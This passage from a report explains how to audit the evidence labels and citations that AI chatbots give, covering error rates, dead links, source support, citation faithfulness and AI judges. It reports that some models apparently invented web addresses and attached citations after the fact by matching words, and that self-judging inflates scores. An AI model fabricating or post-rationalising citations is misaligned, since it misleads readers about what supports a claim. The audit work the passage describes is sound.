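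Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct. The system tagged 200 claims "sourced" and people agreed on 170, so the label's precision is 170/200, or 85%. If precision is low, readers can't rely on the label when they see it. Recall is the share of claims deserving a label that receive it. People found 250 sourced claims and the system tagged 170 of them, so recall is 170/250, or 68%. If recall is low, many claims that deserve the label carry a different one.

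With 200 "sourced" labels, precision has a margin of error of about five percentage points. For "contested", precision is 79% (15 of 19), but the margin is about 18 points. An auditor who wants a useful figure for a rare label has to sample extra claims with that label, then adjust for the oversampling when calculating recall.

### Which errors cost readers most

The worst errors in the table are the ten guesses tagged "sourced", which readers are unlikely to check. The eight disputed claims tagged "sourced" are nearly as bad, since readers see one side of an argument as settled. The twelve inferences tagged "sourced" usually do less harm, because a reader who opens the source won't find the claim there but may find what it was calculated from.

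Tagging a sourced claim "speculative" was a far more common error, with 38 cases. The tag makes readers doubt sound claims, though anyone who looks up the claim can correct the mistake. The harm is greater if a patient ignores a well-documented side effect because of the label.

Overall accuracy counts all these errors equally. The system labels 266 of the 400 claims correctly, or 66.5%. A system that tagged every claim "sourced" would be right on 250, or 62.5%, even though its labels would be worthless. If a false "sourced" label loses 4 points and any other wrong label loses 1, as in the training example, the first system loses 224 points and the second loses 600. Published results should therefore include the full table, so that people who weigh the errors differently can calculate their own scores.

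### Whether the source exists

A citation can fail because the cited page doesn't exist, because it doesn't support the claim, or because the model didn't use it, and each failure needs a separate test.

The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists. Rao and colleagues tried to open the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, then looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open, and 3% to 13% neither opened nor had an archived copy. Those with no copy had probably never existed, though a few may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

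Knowing whether a dead address ever worked helps in finding the cause. About 10% of the addresses from OpenAI's research agent were dead, but most of those had once led to real pages. By contrast, none of the dead addresses from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made them up.

Software can prevent most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or charged for access. Developers have little excuse for letting a chatbot show a "sourced" label with an invented address, but a working link is weak evidence that the label is right.

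### Whether the source supports the claim

Auditors usually measure support with citation precision and citation recall. Thakur and colleagues adapted their versions from a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang, who had crowdworkers judge the citations of commercial AI search engines. A citation scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences. One is fully supported by its citation, one is partly supported, and one has no citation. Precision is 1.5 points divided by two citations, or 75%, and recall is 1.5 points divided by three sentences, or 50%. One system in the TREC evaluation scored 70% for precision but 45% for recall, because it left many sentences without a citation.

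In medicine, *Verifiable by Construction* cites SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of the web sources that models gave for medical answers, in which at least half of the responses lacked full support. Several newer audits cover other systems and subjects:

- Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked.
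- Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports.
- Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

The table adds the human evaluation of SciTrue, the scientific claim checker described earlier, which its developers compared with two commercial search models.

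| Audit | Published | What counts as support | Claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues | October 2025 | The assistant's cited pages support the claim | 74% to 86% |
| Tan and colleagues (SciTrue) | March 2026 | The cited sentence, or an equivalent, is in the source | 75% and 81%; SciTrue 97% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 11 commercial models | May 2026 | The page supports the facts in the sentence | 39% to 77% |
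| *Verifiable by Construction*, 14 models | September 2026 | Exact quotes cover every point in the claim | 13% to 78% |
| Petrova | November 2026 | The claim has support in its sources | About 89% |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests differ so much. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model can fail on sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover. Vykopal and colleagues check uncited text against every source in the conversation, which makes it easier to pass.

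*Verifiable by Construction* reports the strictest test. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quote for 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37%. In one case it advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quote included the recommendation for aspirin and not the week. When an AI judge searched the guideline sections that the model had read, it found full support for 85% of the claims, so most of the failures came from quoting too little, not from making things up. Quoting too little is still a fault in a label that links to a passage, because readers can't confirm the claim from what they see, but the remedy is a longer quote rather than a caution label.

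The amount of searching also affects the score. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools. Between 2 uses and 150, the share of cited claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so the reports would have looked just as well sourced. An auditor should test the settings that users actually get, and test long research reports separately from quick answers.

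A cited page can support a claim and still be a poor source. Vykopal and colleagues found that GPT-5's cited pages supported 83% of its claims about local affairs, but pages from sources rated as credible supported only 64%. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, adds that the source's age, the study's design and the people it covers must also suit the user's situation. For example, a page about adult doses can fully support a claim that would be dangerous for a child.

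Tan and colleagues' evaluation of SciTrue shows why it matters who designs the test. Two science graduates judged about 300 citations per system and agreed on 90% of their judgements, which is a respectable method. But the developers chose the criteria, including whether the system correctly reflected a source's credibility, for instance through citation counts. SciTrue was built to display those counts, and it scored 93% on that criterion, while its two rivals scored 6% and 8%. The gap in factual support is more informative, though the developers ran that test too.

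All these audits measure support for claims, which is mainly relevant to the "sourced" label. None measures how accurately a system applies the labels "inferred", "speculative" and "contested".

### Whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document supports the statement and the model made the statement partly because of that document. If the model answers from memory and only then finds a document to cite, the citation can be correct but isn't faithful.

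Nobody can detect this by reading the answer, so the researchers added a few words from a model's answer to a document it hadn't cited, then asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should ignore the added words. In cases where the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it was relevant, which is the figure mentioned earlier, and 12% of the time if it was random.

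*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeats the test on smaller models, with a control. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

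For the base model, citations followed the added words in 14% to 15% of cases on two sets of questions, 9% on a third and 3% on a fourth. Such a test can easily mislead without a control. When the researchers added words to a passage that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited it 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words, it cited the passage every time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for a similar case but had no such control.

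A "sourced" label can be correct even when the citation is unfaithful, so auditors should report faithfulness separately. This matters most if the product tells users that an answer is "based on" its sources, because a model that attaches citations by matching words will probably also attach them to claims it has recalled incorrectly.

Research agents complicate the test because one part of the system may write from another part's notes. Annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) judge sentences against the agents' plans and research notes as well as the list of sources. This can show whether the final text departs from the notes. But the text can also match a note that misreports the source page, so the auditor has to check the text against the notes and the notes against the page.

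### How far to trust an AI judge

Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for human verification. At that rate, labelling 400 claims would cost about $3,000, and doing so every week for each of ten chatbots would cost more than $1.5 million a year. A continuing audit will therefore need AI judges for much of the work.

AI judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 88% of 49 claims, while the AI judges agreed with one of them on 80% to 90% of 102 claims. For *Verifiable by Construction*, two of its authors labelled 70 cases without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.85, and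 their agreement with the judge was 0.86 for one and 0.81 for the other.

An AI judge can agree well with people on average but poorly on unusual cases. The healthcare review describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when validating medical concepts, with a kappa of 0.78, but the kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. An auditor should plant some errors in the sample, such as a changed dose or a reversed conclusion, and count how many the judge catches.

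Human judges can also be wrong about whether a passage supports a sentence. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed. In the cases where the original judge had not seen GPT-4o's answer, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. The original judges had missed supporting sentences in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as labeling a sentence partially supported because the passage had a similar theme.

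A judge's errors also distort the final score. If *P* is the true precision of the "sourced" label, *s* the share of correct labels that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong labels that it accepts, the measured precision is

*m* = *Ps* + (1 − *P*)*f*.

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. A system with a true precision of 85% will then score 84%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. A system with a true precision of 60% will score 65%. If people label a random part of the sample, the auditor can estimate *s* and *f* and work backwards:

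*P* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This correction fails if the judge accepts wrong labels more often from some systems than from others, which is the main danger when a model checks its own labels. A model that misread a page while writing the answer may misread it again while checking. The worse the labels are, the more this inflates the score. If the model accepts half of its own wrong labels instead of 20%, a true precision of 85% becomes a score of 88%, and 60% becomes 77%.

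Evidence on whether models acting as judges favour their own answers is mixed. *Verifiable by Construction* used DeepSeek V4 Flash both as a judge and as one of the models under test, and a comparison with two other judges showed no sign of favouritism. But the same model also selected the claims to judge, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this had an effect.

Using another company's model as the judge helps, but it doesn't make the judge fully independent. In the disputed TREC cases, Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o much more than the other human judge did (kappa of 0.60 versus 0.29 in the cases judged without GPT-4o's answer). Some of that agreement may arise because both models often chose "partial support". Auditors should therefore have people check a random sample of the claims on which the AI judges agree, as well as those on which they disagree. They should also avoid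 any judge that helped to train the system, because the system may have learned that judge's weaknesses.

### Who could run a continuing audit

The company has the best access but also the strongest reason to choose a test that makes its labels look accurate. Fact-checkers, universities and public broadcasters have less access but more independence, and some already do similar work. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants' answers about the news in 14 languages. A network like this can check local sources that a single English-speaking team would miss.

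The closest thing to a continuing public audit is a planned year-long series from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency overlaps with evidence labels because it includes expressing uncertainty, citing good sources and separating fact from opinion.

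The answers were often accurate, but some gave outdated information as current, and several models presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A "sourced" label on such an answer could be correct and still mislead someone in Scotland. Asking the questions daily also showed that some models changed their answers, which a single round of testing can't show. But 22 questions are too few to estimate the precision of each label in each subject.

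How much an auditor can test depends on access.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Whether sources exist and support the claims | The public product and saved copies of the cited pages |
| How many sourced claims the system failed to label | Every page the system retrieved, including uncited ones |
| Whether the model used a source | A way to alter a retrieved page and rerun the question |
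| How accurate labels are in ordinary use | A random sample of real questions, with personal details removed |

Outsiders can do the first of these today. Vykopal and colleagues used the assistants' public websites instead of the programming interfaces for developers, because the two may behave differently. Answering other questions requires the company's help. Rao and colleagues could only guess why one research agent invented more links than another, because they couldn't see how either system worked.

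The auditor also needs to know when the company changes the model. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription level, location, language and earlier conversations among other factors that can alter a chatbot's answers. An auditor should record all of these and use ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, which lets others check its work but also helps companies prepare for the test. Publishing old questions and keeping some new ones secret until the next round would be safer.

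According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there was broad agreement on giving independent auditors access to companies' systems. Each company's agreement with its auditor should guarantee access for a fixed period, so that the company can't withdraw it after a bad result, and should let the auditor publish without the company's approval. Companies could pay into a common fund, so that no auditor depends financially on the company it is testing.

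### Showing the results to users

Results are more useful to the public if they name the products, because people can't use an average to choose between chatbots. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, audited ten chatbots every month for a year before it published their individual scores. On average, the chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of tests on controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier.

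The best place to show the result of an accuracy check is probably behind the label. A user who taps "sourced" on a health claim could read, "In October, auditors checked 200 of these labels on health answers, and 30 were wrong." The note should name the auditor and the model version, and link to the full table of results. Counts of wrong labels are harder to misread than "85% accurate", which some readers would take as the chance that this particular claim is true.

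The number is still an average, so a "sourced" label on a long report may be much less reliable than one on a simple date. The company should show separate figures for cases like these where the audit covers enough claims, and remove old figures when it replaces the model. An outdated number could mislead users, since readers in Li and Aral's experiment responded even to random approval ratings.
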